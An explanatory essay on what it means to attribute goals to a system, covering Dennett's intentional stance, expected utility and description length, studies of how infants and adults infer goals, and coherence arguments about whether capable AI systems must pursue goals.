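# Attributing Goals to Agents: What It Explains and Predicts, and When Behaviour Counts as Optimisation

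## What does it mean to say that a system has a goal?

To attribute a goal to a system is to describe it as acting to bring about some result, in order to explain or predict what it does. People do this when they say that a mouse wants the cheese, that a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20 degrees, or that a chess program is playing for a win. Several disciplines have built on this everyday practice. Philosophers use it to explain what beliefs and desires are, economists and decision theorists use it to model choice, and computer scientists use it to infer from a record of behaviour what a person or machine is trying to achieve. These disciplines have no agreed way to tell when an attribution is right, and Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method yet exists for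 attributing goals reliably.

### The mouse and the cheese

A *system* is whatever someone is describing, whether or not it is an agent. Its *environment* is everything outside it that it can affect or that can affect it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes their interaction as a series of steps. At each step the system receives an *observation* and returns an *action*, and the next observation may depend on all observations and actions so far.

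*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with all of these parts. A mouse sits at the centre of a grid, and a block of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. The mouse is the system, the grid and the cheese are its environment, the side on which it detects the cheese is its observation, and the move is its action. The *outcome* is whether the mouse gets the cheese, which depends on the move and on where the cheese was.

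A *policy* is the rule that gives the system's action, or the probability of each action, for each observation. The mouse has two possible observations and two possible actions, so it has only four policies that don't involve chance: move towards the cheese, move away from it, always go left, and always go right. The mouse gets the cheese every time under the first policy, never under the second, and half the time on average under the other two. MacDermott and colleagues consider a policy that does involve chance, in which the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. This mouse looks as if it wants cheese but sometimes makes mistakes.

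A system's policy is what it does in each situation, whether by reflex or by plan. An *agent* is a system that someone describes as choosing its actions for the sake of their expected results. Orseau and colleagues base their whole account on this difference between descriptions. In their vocabulary, we can describe the same mouse as a "device", by stating directly which outputs follow which inputs, or as an agent, by stating what it is optimising and deriving the outputs from that.

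### Targets and utility functions

The simplest way to attribute a goal to a system is to name a *target*, a set of outcomes towards which its behaviour supposedly tends. *Goal-Directedness*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a goal as a single state of the world that an agent tries to achieve. A set is more convenient, because hardly any of what people call goals specify one exact state of the world. If a mouse's goal is to find cheese, it reaches the target whether it finds the cheese on the left or on the right.

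Somebody has to decide which outcomes belong in the set. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask of this same mouse whether any cheese will do or only this piece, whether cheese it can eat only later would still attract it, and whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy the goal. Different answers put different outcomes in the set, and we can't choose between them by watching the mouse in a grid with one piece of ordinary cheese.

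A target also divides outcomes into two classes, which is often too coarse. *2534 Lecture 2*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes on decision-making, gives the example of someone who prefers coffee to orange juice and orange juice to tea. The goal "get coffee" describes this person well enough while there is coffee. If the coffee runs out, we need the full ranking to predict that they will choose juice over tea.

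A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome in such a ranking, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A target is the special case with only two values. MacDermott and colleagues, for example, use +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that decision theorists today usually treat utility as a measure of preference, and that the preferences need not be selfish. Utility in this sense is not money or pleasure, and someone may give a higher utility to a donation than to a lavish dinner.

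What the numbers represent depends on how one obtains them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent this ranking. To measure the relative sizes of the gaps, one offers the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusts the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the scale. The utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be 0, 3/4 and 1, or 1, 4 and 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps are not.

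### Expected utility

The mouse in the example knows where the cheese is, so it can pick the better outcome. Suppose instead that it catches only a faint smell, a little stronger from the left. Its choice then depends on how likely it thinks the cheese is to be on each side, as well as on what it prefers. Decision theorists handle this by separating actions from *states*, which are features of the world that help determine the outcome but that the agent does not control. Here the two states are cheese on the left and cheese on the right. The agent's *credence* in a state is the probability it gives to that state.

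The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by these credences. In the version that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, one takes each state in turn, multiplies the credence in it by the utility of what the action would bring about in it, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s)

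P(s) is the credence in state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that action a has in that state. Let the mouse have a credence of 0.7 that the cheese is on the left and 0.3 that it is on the right, with utilities of +1 and −1 as before. Then:

EU(left) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

EU(right) = 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4

Suppose an agent wants cheese and believes there is a 70% chance that it is on the left and a 30% chance that it is on the right. If the agent maximises expected utility, it will go left. Even if its credences are accurate, it will miss the cheese three times in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence that it didn't want the cheese.

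The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as soon as there is a third outcome. Suppose now that a crumb of bread always lies on the right, while the cheese lies on the left with probability 0.7 and is otherwise absent. Going left is still worth 0.4, and going right is worth the utility of the crumb. If that utility is 0, the mouse should go left, and if it is 0.6, the mouse should go right, although in both cases it ranks cheese above crumb and crumb above nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Two utility functions rank the outcomes identically, but taking the umbrella is better under one (an expected utility of 5 against 4) and leaving it is better under the other (4.4 against 4).

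Expected utility theory is primarily a theory of how an agent ought to choose, but an observer who attributes goals to an agent uses it to predict what the agent will do. The observer assumes that the agent has certain credences and utilities, computes which action has the highest expected utility given them, and predicts that action. The prediction can fail even for people, whose choices depart from the theory in many situations.

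### Dennett's three stances

The best-known philosophical account of goal attribution is an informal version of that procedure. In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three "stances", or strategies for predicting what a system will do.

Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts a system's behaviour from its material make-up and the laws of nature. A cook does this when judging what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that the system will work as designed. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from the dial when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Predicting what the clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires the physical stance, because it may no longer work as designed.

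Taking the *intentional stance* means treating the system as a rational agent. We work out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to desire, and predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. ("Intentional" is a technical term here for the way beliefs and desires are about things. It does not mean "on purpose".) In Dennett's example, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. We can predict which way it will go without knowing about its training or nervous system. In decision theory, the beliefs become credences and the desires become utilities.

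The table applies each stance to a stone, a thermostat and a chess program.

| | Stone in flight | Thermostat | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical stance | Compute the path from the stone's speed and the pull of gravity | Trace how a change in heat moves a metal strip and closes a circuit | Trace the current through every transistor |
| Design stance | No function to reason from, unless someone has given the stone one, as a doorstop for example | Below the set temperature, the heating comes on | Follow the instructions in the program |
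| Intentional stance | It wants to reach the ground | It believes that the room is too cold and wants it warmer, so it turns on the boiler | It wants to win, so it will play the strongest move it can find |

All nine cells contain descriptions a person could give, but some are more useful than others. Orseau and colleagues point out that "It wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone follows a parabola rather than another path. Newton's laws give the parabola directly. They consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett spells out the intentional description of a thermostat set to 65 degrees. The thermostat detects that the room is colder than 65, wants it to be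 65, and closes the switch because it believes this will warm the room, but an engineer loses nothing by leaving this description out.

Attributing a goal is more useful in the case of the chess program. According to Dennett, the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent could predict their moves better by working out the most rational move, given the rules and the aim of checkmate. Orseau and colleagues give a more recent example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go. One of its components, a neural network that proposes moves, plays at a high level without looking ahead. Any mechanical description of that network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win at go" fits on one line.

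The stances are ways of predicting, and we can use all three on the same system. With Dennett's chess computer, an opponent takes the intentional stance, a programmer trying to improve it takes the design stance, and a repairer takes the physical stance. Predicting from design takes less work than predicting from physics, and predicting from rationality takes less still, but each step adds assumptions. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks. An intentional-stance prediction fails then too, and also if the design is poor, as when a program in working order overlooks a strong move.

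### Behaving as if, representing, and consciously wanting

"The mouse wants the cheese" can mean at least three things, and people slide easily from one to another.

The weakest claim is that the mouse behaves *as if* it had the goal, meaning that the description fits what the mouse does and lets an observer predict it well. *Goal-directedness* is the degree of that fit. Dennett claimed no more than this in 1971. His definition does not require that the chess computer really have beliefs and desires, and he was content to call them "Intentional whatnots", since the name makes no difference to the prediction. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he went further and argued that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in bulk by attributing beliefs and desires to it is a believer in the fullest sense, with no deeper fact to discover. An imagined critic in *Can AI systems have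 free will?* (2026) takes the opposing view, granting that it may be useful to talk as if AI systems were agents but insisting that in reality they are only mechanisms.

A stronger claim is that something inside the mouse *represents* the goal. The LessWrong entry describes agents that represent both the present state and the state they are aiming for, compare the two, and plan how to get from one to the other. It contrasts them with simple learners whose policy maps situations directly to actions but still brings the environment to the same end state. In the two-way grid, a mouse with a reflex that turns it towards the stronger smell would make the same moves as a mouse with an internal map showing the cheese, but only the mouse with the map represents where it is going.

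Researchers usually have to look inside a system to tell such cases apart. Arghal and colleagues did both kinds of test on a large language model that had to steer through a grid to a goal square. They compared its moves with the best available moves, which gives evidence about the as-if claim. They also trained small decoders, called probes, on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map that included the approximate position of the goal square. This is evidence that the model represents the square's location, but it is harder to establish whether the model represents the square *as its goal* and not merely as a feature of the grid.

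The strongest claim is that the mouse *consciously* wants the cheese, so that the wanting feels like something to the mouse. Neither of the weaker claims implies this. A chess program may fit the description "trying to win", and may even store a representation of checkmate, without anyone supposing that it consciously wants to win. Rajcic and Søgaard list as an open question whether it is possible to want cheese without being aware of it. We can predict behaviour without answering that question, as Dennett did when he applied the intentional stance to computers without taking any view of their consciousness. The weaker claims, that a system acts as if it had a goal and that it represents one, are the ones that matter for explaining and predicting behaviour.

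Goals in these two senses raise two questions. The first is what attributing a goal helps an observer explain or predict. If one observer says that the mouse wants cheese and another has a complete list of its movements, what can the first explain or predict that the second cannot? The second question is when the attribution is warranted. A person can say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, and the stone will land there, so something more than a true prediction must distinguish the mouse from the stone.

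## What do we learn about a system by giving it a goal?

An observer with a complete list of the mouse's movements might reasonably doubt that a goal adds anything to it. Dennett discusses an extreme form of this doubt, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. In this version, Martians are so good at physics that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle, and humans are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict the Dow Jones index's closing value days ahead without knowing that anyone on Wall Street buys or sells anything. If they can do this without mentioning beliefs or desires, beliefs and desires may seem to be only a convenience for observers who cannot do the physics.

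### What the Martians miss

Dennett replies with the case of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. But the market would have behaved the same way if he had dialled with another finger or used other words, or if a different broker had placed the order. Martians who don't realise this have missed a pattern, even though all their predictions are correct. Dennett compares them to someone who has studied one spark plug but doesn't understand the engine, because they don't know that plugs of other designs would work in the same socket.

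A Martian could repeat the calculation for each alternative movement and find the same effect on the market every time. This would produce an endless list of movements, but the Martian would still need some way to say what they have in common, which we can do briefly by calling them "ways of ordering 500 shares".

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She learns that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but has to calculate everything that happens on the way, including how the car avoids a collision by slowing at a junction five miles off. The Earthling knows nothing about the junction, but the prediction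 holds across many possible journeys, because with different traffic the driver would have braked somewhere else and still come home.

The Earthling's prediction is also less detailed, since it doesn't include the car's route. In a typical chess position, the intentional stance usually narrows the many legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. It can't predict a trader's exact purchases, though it may justify confidence that the trader won't buy utilities today. Dennett regards the lack of detail as an advantage, because it lets an observer chain predictions together. If the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, we could predict the emergency meeting, the suspension, the news conference, the editorials and the letters to the editor, which no practical extension of physics would let us do.

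Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact. Dennett concludes that the patterns in behaviour it picks out are objective, a claim he developed in a later essay, *Real Patterns*.

### Situations that nobody has observed

A record of behaviour covers only the situations that have occurred. Suppose a week's record shows the mouse going left whenever the cheese was on the left, and right whenever it was on the right. An experimenter now puts the cheese straight ahead, behind a short wall. The record has no entry for this, but an observer who thinks the mouse wants the cheese and knows how to reach it predicts that it will walk round the wall.

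To predict what a mouse will do from a week's record of its moves, an observer needs a further assumption, for example that the mouse will repeat its most frequent move. The observer could instead assume that the mouse has a particular goal, or that it heads towards the strongest smell. The smell rule fits the same record as the goal, but it may imply that the mouse will end up pressed against a wall. Attributing a goal therefore commits the observer to predictions about new cases, some of which may be false.

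Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates the risk with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and uses the minimax algorithm, which works through the possible continuations, assuming the opponent also plays as well as possible. The other uses a *lookup table*, which lists the move to make in each position. They can play identically, so "it is trying to win" predicts both equally well. If someone changes the winning condition and tells both programs, the minimax player will adapt, but the lookup table will keep making the old moves. Someone who had seen only the old games could not have told which program the goal would still describe.

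### Goals as short descriptions

Campolo's post *Goals and short descriptions* builds on Shah's example and describes the contrast in terms of *description length*. A policy's description length, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in its shortest full description in a fixed language, such as a programming language.

Suppose a system is in a maze of 10 by 10 squares, and in each square it observes where it is and moves north, south, east or west. Specifying one of four moves takes two bits, so a policy can be written as a table of moves for all 100 squares in 200 bits. A typical policy gives an arbitrary move for each square, and no description of it is much shorter than the table. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible tables but fewer than 2¹⁹⁰ descriptions of 189 bits or less, so fewer than one policy in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

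A policy that leads to the exit is different. Campolo writes it as

π = RL(p(D))

Here D is the map of the maze. The procedure p reads the map and assigns a reward to each square, 1 for the exit and the same small negative number for all the others. RL stands for reinforcement learning, a method that improves a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. Campolo assumes an ideal version that finds the best policy, π. Neither p nor RL contains anything about a particular maze, so the same program works for mazes of any size. Suppose the program takes 4,000 bits.

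| | 10 × 10 maze | 1,000 × 1,000 maze |
|---|---|---|
| Number of squares | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Table of moves | 200 bits | 2,000,000 bits |
| Reward procedure and optimiser | 4,000 bits | 4,000 bits |

In the small maze the table is 20 times shorter than the program, and in the large maze it is 500 times longer. They are the same length at 2,000 squares, a maze of about 45 by 45. Below that size, listing what the system does takes fewer bits than describing it as looking for the exit. The mouse in the two-way grid is an extreme case because its whole policy takes two bits, so the goal of getting cheese can't shorten the description until the mouse faces more varied situations.

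The figure of 4,000 bits depends on the language, and would be far lower in one with a built-in command for solving mazes. But switching languages changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, whatever the size of the maze, so it can move the break-even point without changing the result for very large mazes. The comparison also assumes the map is already known. Describing the walls as well would take many more bits, and knowing the goal would save none of those extra bits. Dennett's Earthling similarly benefits from already knowing about roads and wine shops.

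One can construct a reward function to fit any policy, so the existence of one is not sufficient evidence of a goal. If the rewards follow no pattern, describing them takes about as many bits as the table of moves. Campolo therefore treats a policy as a sign of a goal only when the reward procedure is short compared with the environment.

Short descriptions have a drawback, which Campolo raises as a problem for designers of AI systems. A mistake in one entry of the table affects only one square, but if p picks out the wrong square as the exit, the moves may be wrong across much of the maze. An observer who attributes the wrong goal may likewise predict many of the moves incorrectly.

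Readers objected in the comments on the post that a policy of always taking action A has an extremely short description but doesn't seem goal-directed. Campolo agreed that it isn't, because such a system does nothing to make sure it can still perform A if something goes wrong. A reader then suggested that the supposed goal is too "local", since it concerns only the system's own output. Campolo found locality a useful distinction, but did not accept that a goal in the sense of a short description has to be about the world.

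Another reply is that a short description counts in favour of a goal only if the best description without the goal is longer. Orseau and colleagues make this comparison between agents and devices. "It wants to go left" is no shorter than "it always goes left", but describing the behaviour in the large maze without mentioning the exit takes something like two million bits. Formal measures of goal-directedness, such as the one MacDermott and colleagues propose, quantify how well a goal fits.

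The other difficulty was deciding which number measures the complexity of a chess program like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. The commenter supposed that it takes 100 bytes of code to recognise checkmate, which is the program's goal, 50,000 bytes to train the network, and a billion bytes to store the trained network that plays chess.

By the definition of description length, the answer is about 50,000 bytes, because a program that trains the network and then runs it will produce the same moves. It doesn't matter that this takes a year. The commenter anticipated and accepted this answer, but explained that the question was about the computation that runs while the agent is playing. A program that searches through possible moves works very differently from a network that goes straight from position to move. Description length doesn't capture that difference,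 because with unlimited time one can train a network on the search program's answers until the two agree.

This saves the definition, but a short description may still not give useful predictions. An opponent can't spend a year retraining AlphaZero to find out its next move. Instead, the opponent combines the goal of winning with a human player's knowledge of chess, and gets a handful of plausible moves. The goal alone also describes real networks only approximately, because they sometimes blunder, while a perfect optimiser with the goal of winning would play perfect chess.

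### How people attribute goals

People attribute goals quickly and on very little evidence. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the actions of living beings, usually people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In one typical account, two men fight over a girl, who hides in a room and then escapes with one of them. The other student wrote almost entirely about shapes, but even she once called the large triangle "he".

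A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. Because of those instructions, only the first group shows that people see goals in the film unprompted. Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chase" in their own summary of the film because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to follow. They were making Campolo's point about short descriptions in passing, two decades before anyone had defined description length.

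Infants may do something similar before they can talk. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, studied this by measuring how long infants looked at events. Infants tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016). The infants repeatedly watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over an obstacle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed two new films. In one the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

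*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes an experiment in which infants of nine and twelve months saw a circle jump over an obstacle. Once the obstacle was gone, they looked longer at the same jump than at a straight path. Infants who had learned only the movement should have found the straight path more surprising, because the jump was familiar. The jump was not simply more interesting to look at, since other infants, who had first seen the circle jump with the obstacle behind it and nothing to jump over, did not show this pattern. Csibra also describes a chase in which a large ball followed a small one off the screen, taking a detour around a gap too narrow for it. When the experimenters widened the gap, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. They had never seen it catch the small ball, so if they were attributing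 a goal at all, they must have worked it out from the pursuit.

Skerry and Spelke (2014) report that some psychologists doubt the infants were attributing goals, because infants could learn what paths to expect from statistical regularities alone. A related finding also failed to replicate. In the original study, 11-month-olds seemed to anticipate that a hand would reach for the same object as before, even after the object had swapped places with another. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019) repeated the test in several laboratories and found that infants expected the hand to follow its old path. That test measures where infants look before an action finishes, while the jumping experiments measure their reaction afterwards, so both results may be right. Still, the failed replication makes it less certain that infants of this age use goals to predict actions.

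For adults there is more precise evidence about how they choose between possible goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people a dot moving through a simple maze and compared their judgements with a model based on Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path, maze) ∝ P(path | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze)

The model calculates how likely each path would be for an agent that has a given goal and usually, but not always, takes an efficient route. It then uses these probabilities to infer how likely each goal is given the path. Suppose goals A and B start out equally likely, and the dot goes round a wall that has a gap in it. If an agent heading for A would do this with probability 0.6, and one heading for B with probability 0.2 because the gap offers a short cut to B, then A is now three times as likely as B. People reasoned in much the same way. After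 seeing the dot go round such a wall, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the dot's latest moves fitted both goals equally well.

In the first experiment, 16 people judged a dot's goal at points along its path in 99 short animations. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths from different starting points and predicted the path from a new one. The table gives the correlation between people's judgements and the predictions of four models. The last model assumes that the dot is heading for whatever it has just moved towards.

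| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model at the first task, so those results alone are weak evidence that people reason about planning. People need more than that rule to predict a path from a new starting point. In the third task, observers also risk inferring too many goals. They could explain any detour on a commuter's route by supposing an errand there, and with enough errands they could fit any route exactly. Baker and colleagues found that people were fairly careful about this. They inferred a subgoal when the detour was large, and were more confident when the dot passed through the same place from several starting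 points.

These participants were told that the dots were intelligent aliens, so the experiments tested how people choose a goal once they assume that there is one. The correlations measure only agreement with people's judgements, since the dots had no real goals. Heider and Simmel's film shows how readily people assume that a moving shape has a goal. The infant studies suggest that this assumption depends more on how a thing moves than on what it is. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues concluded in *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999) that infants do not restrict goals to people, animals or even recognisable agents.

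The impression that something has a goal is therefore poor evidence that it has one, but attributing a goal to it may still be useful. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. The electrician used this idea to protect Dennett's water pump. Such a description can mislead if it is taken too far, for instance if someone expects lightning to learn from being tricked.

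### Is the explanation circular?

Suppose we say that a mouse went left because it wanted the cheese. If our only evidence that it wanted the cheese is that it went left, we learn nothing from attributing the goal that we didn't already know from watching the mouse.

Dennett gives an example in which we learn nothing new by giving a system a goal. He describes the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He correctly predicts from this that it will stay put, but everyone already knew that, and he chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

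We can infer a goal from behaviour and then explain the behaviour by the goal without circularity, provided the goal has consequences beyond that behaviour. A doctor may likewise infer an infection from a fever and then explain the fever by the infection. This explanation would be empty if "infection" meant only "whatever caused this fever", but an infection has other effects, which a blood test can detect. Csibra's test for whether an action serves a goal is to ask whether we would still expect the action when the goal doesn't require it. If someone pulls a cork to get at the wine, we would not expect them to pull it when the bottle is empty.

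Independent evidence for a goal can come from behaviour we didn't use to infer it, as when Baker and colleagues asked for predictions from a new starting point. It can also be available before the system acts, since the intentional stance starts from what a system needs and what it has been in a position to learn. If we know that a mouse hasn't eaten for a day and has just seen where the cheese is, we can attribute the goal of reaching the cheese before the mouse moves, and its behaviour may then prove us wrong. Evidence from inside the mouse can also help if it shows that a state representing the cheese controls the movement.

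Passing such tests shows that the goal predicts behaviour, but it may not explain it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of explanation by asking why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" refers to a state after the crossing, and it is a good answer if crossing was a sensible way to get there. "It wanted to be on the other side" refers to a state of the chicken before it crossed, which may have caused it to cross. The later state can't be the cause, and it may never come about, as when one ball chases another and never catches it. To claim that a goal caused a system's behaviour, one therefore has to show that something in the system existed before the behaviour and affected it.

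We can predict a system's behaviour by giving it a goal without knowing what about the system makes the predictions succeed. Dennett notes that a behaviourist could read "she wants ice cream" as shorthand for a long history in which eating ice cream was rewarding. Other theorists expect to find an internal state for each belief, built from parts as a sentence is built from words. The behaviourist and these theorists could make the same predictions. Dennett thinks the pattern in people's behaviour is beyond doubt, but that a matching pattern in the brain is a separate hypothesis, which might be false.

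A goal can explain why a system did one thing rather than another, even when the mechanism is unknown. If the mouse takes the long way round because it wants the cheese on the far side and a wall blocks the short way, the positions of the cheese and the wall both made a difference. This explanation implies that the mouse would have gone straight without the wall, and an experimenter can test this by removing the wall. The claim that a lectern stays put because it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world fails this kind of test, because the lectern would not move even if the centre moved to another town and someone told it so.

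## Can any behaviour at all be described as pursuing a goal?

Dennett could describe his lectern as a rational agent because he chose its beliefs and desires after seeing what it did. Similarly, after seeing how any system behaves, an observer can choose a utility function that its behaviour maximises. If "having a goal" meant only "maximising some utility function", everything would have a goal.

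### A utility function for a twitching robot

Rohin Shah, who compared the two noughts-and-crosses programs, illustrates this with a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose someone tosses a coin 60 times and stores the results in the robot as a list. Each second for a minute, the robot reads the next entry and swings its arm left for heads or right for tails. Hardly anyone would say that this robot is trying to achieve something.

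A *history* is the full record of what a system observes and does from start to finish. The robot has no sensors, so its possible histories are the possible sequences of 60 swings. There are 2⁶⁰ of them, or about a billion billion. We watch the robot for a minute, write down the sequence it performs, and define a utility function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to every other. The robot has scored 1, and any other sequence would have scored 0, so it has maximised utility. If the coin had fallen differently, we would have assigned the 1 to another sequence and reached the same conclusion.

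This utility function covers only what the robot did. Shah also gives a version that covers what a system would do in situations that never arise. It awards a point at every step where the system takes the action that its policy prescribes for the history so far. Any system earns every possible point in every environment, because the function is defined by its policy. The function must award nothing after the first departure from the policy, since otherwise a system could earn more points overall by departing once if that kept it running for longer.

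Neither function helps us predict anything. We can't write either one down until we know what the robot does, and assigning a utility of 1 to the 60 swings we saw doesn't let us predict the 61st. By contrast, attributing to the mouse the goal of reaching the cheese let us predict what it would do at a wall it had never encountered.

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out Shah's argument that maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system is goal-directed, because all behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed. Fernandez accepts this reasoning but thinks Shah overlooks a connection between utility maximisation and goal-directedness. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about histories, since an agent could always rank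 the history that occurred above all others.

### What the coherence arguments prove

Shah was responding to people who expect very capable AI systems to pursue goals because of *coherence arguments*. These arguments aim to show that an agent will act against its own interests unless its choices fit a utility function. They usually start from a theorem about preferences between lotteries, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The theorem has four axioms. For an agent choosing between trips to Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, they are:

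- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, then it likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, then it prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. The same goes for other odds and other third outcomes.
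- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, then it will give up a certain trip to Bangkok for a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam if the chance of Cardiff is high enough, and will refuse the gamble if that chance is low enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function ranks the lotteries in the same order by expected utility.

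Shah reads the theorem as a way to describe choices briefly. Ten cities make 45 pairs, so a full record of an agent's choices between them has 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten cities gives the same information. There are infinitely many lotteries over the ten cities, so nobody could list every choice between them, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers are enough to describe all those choices. The axioms don't restrict what the numbers are.

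The theorem also doesn't show that an agent who violates an axiom will lose anything by it. To show that, philosophers use a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that together leave it worse off. Suppose a traveller violates Transitivity by preferring Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, each time strongly enough to pay £1 to swap tickets. She starts with £100 and a ticket to Amsterdam. A dealer swaps it for a ticket to Bangkok for £1, swaps that for Cardiff for another £1, and swaps that for Amsterdam for a third. She now has the ticket she started with and £97. After 33 such rounds, she has the same ticket and £1. No utility function over the three cities fits her preferences, because Cardiff's utility would have to be higher than Bangkok's, Bangkok's higher than Amsterdam's, and Amsterdam's higher than Cardiff's.

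A traveller who foresaw these trades might refuse the first swap, so more careful versions of the argument assume an agent that knows every trade in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson finds compelling money-pump arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but a weaker case for Continuity. An agent that violates Continuity may pay a penny to remove even the tiniest risk of some disaster, which looks strange but isn't a certain loss.

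Neither the theorem nor the money pump shows that an agent has a goal in the ordinary sense, because both leave open what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are cities and sums of money, the traveller has wasted £99, but if they are whole histories, she may prefer an afternoon of swapping tickets to an afternoon of keeping her money, and such preferences can satisfy all four axioms. We call her exploited because we assume that she cares about where she goes and how much money she has left, which is reasonable for a traveller but doesn't follow from the axioms.

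### States or histories?

The obvious remedy is to require that preferences concern states of the world at a single time, not histories. Richard Ngo illustrated the difference with an agent that pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. The agent has wasted $150 if it cares only about where it is, but an agent that cares about histories may like round trips. People who cite such trips as examples of incoherence must therefore have preferences over states in mind.

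Ngo found two problems with defining goals in terms of states of the world. One is that this excludes some ordinary goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, and there may be no single snapshot of the world that shows whether this has happened. Shah suggested another example, a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end and would not be satisfied by playing the last note with a false memory of having played the rest.

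Preferences over states also rule out little behaviour. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without acting against its preferences. An observer who can also choose which beliefs to attribute to the agent can explain almost any choice by a sufficiently odd belief. And nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who arrives back in San Francisco is older and remembers the trip, so she has never chosen twice between the same options. One can forbid widespread indifference, unreasonable beliefs and attention to trivial differences, but then what counts as pursuing a goal depends mostly on human judgements about what is reasonable and what is trivial. Ngo concluded that it would be better to talk openly about goal-directedness, which everyone knows is a matter of judgement.

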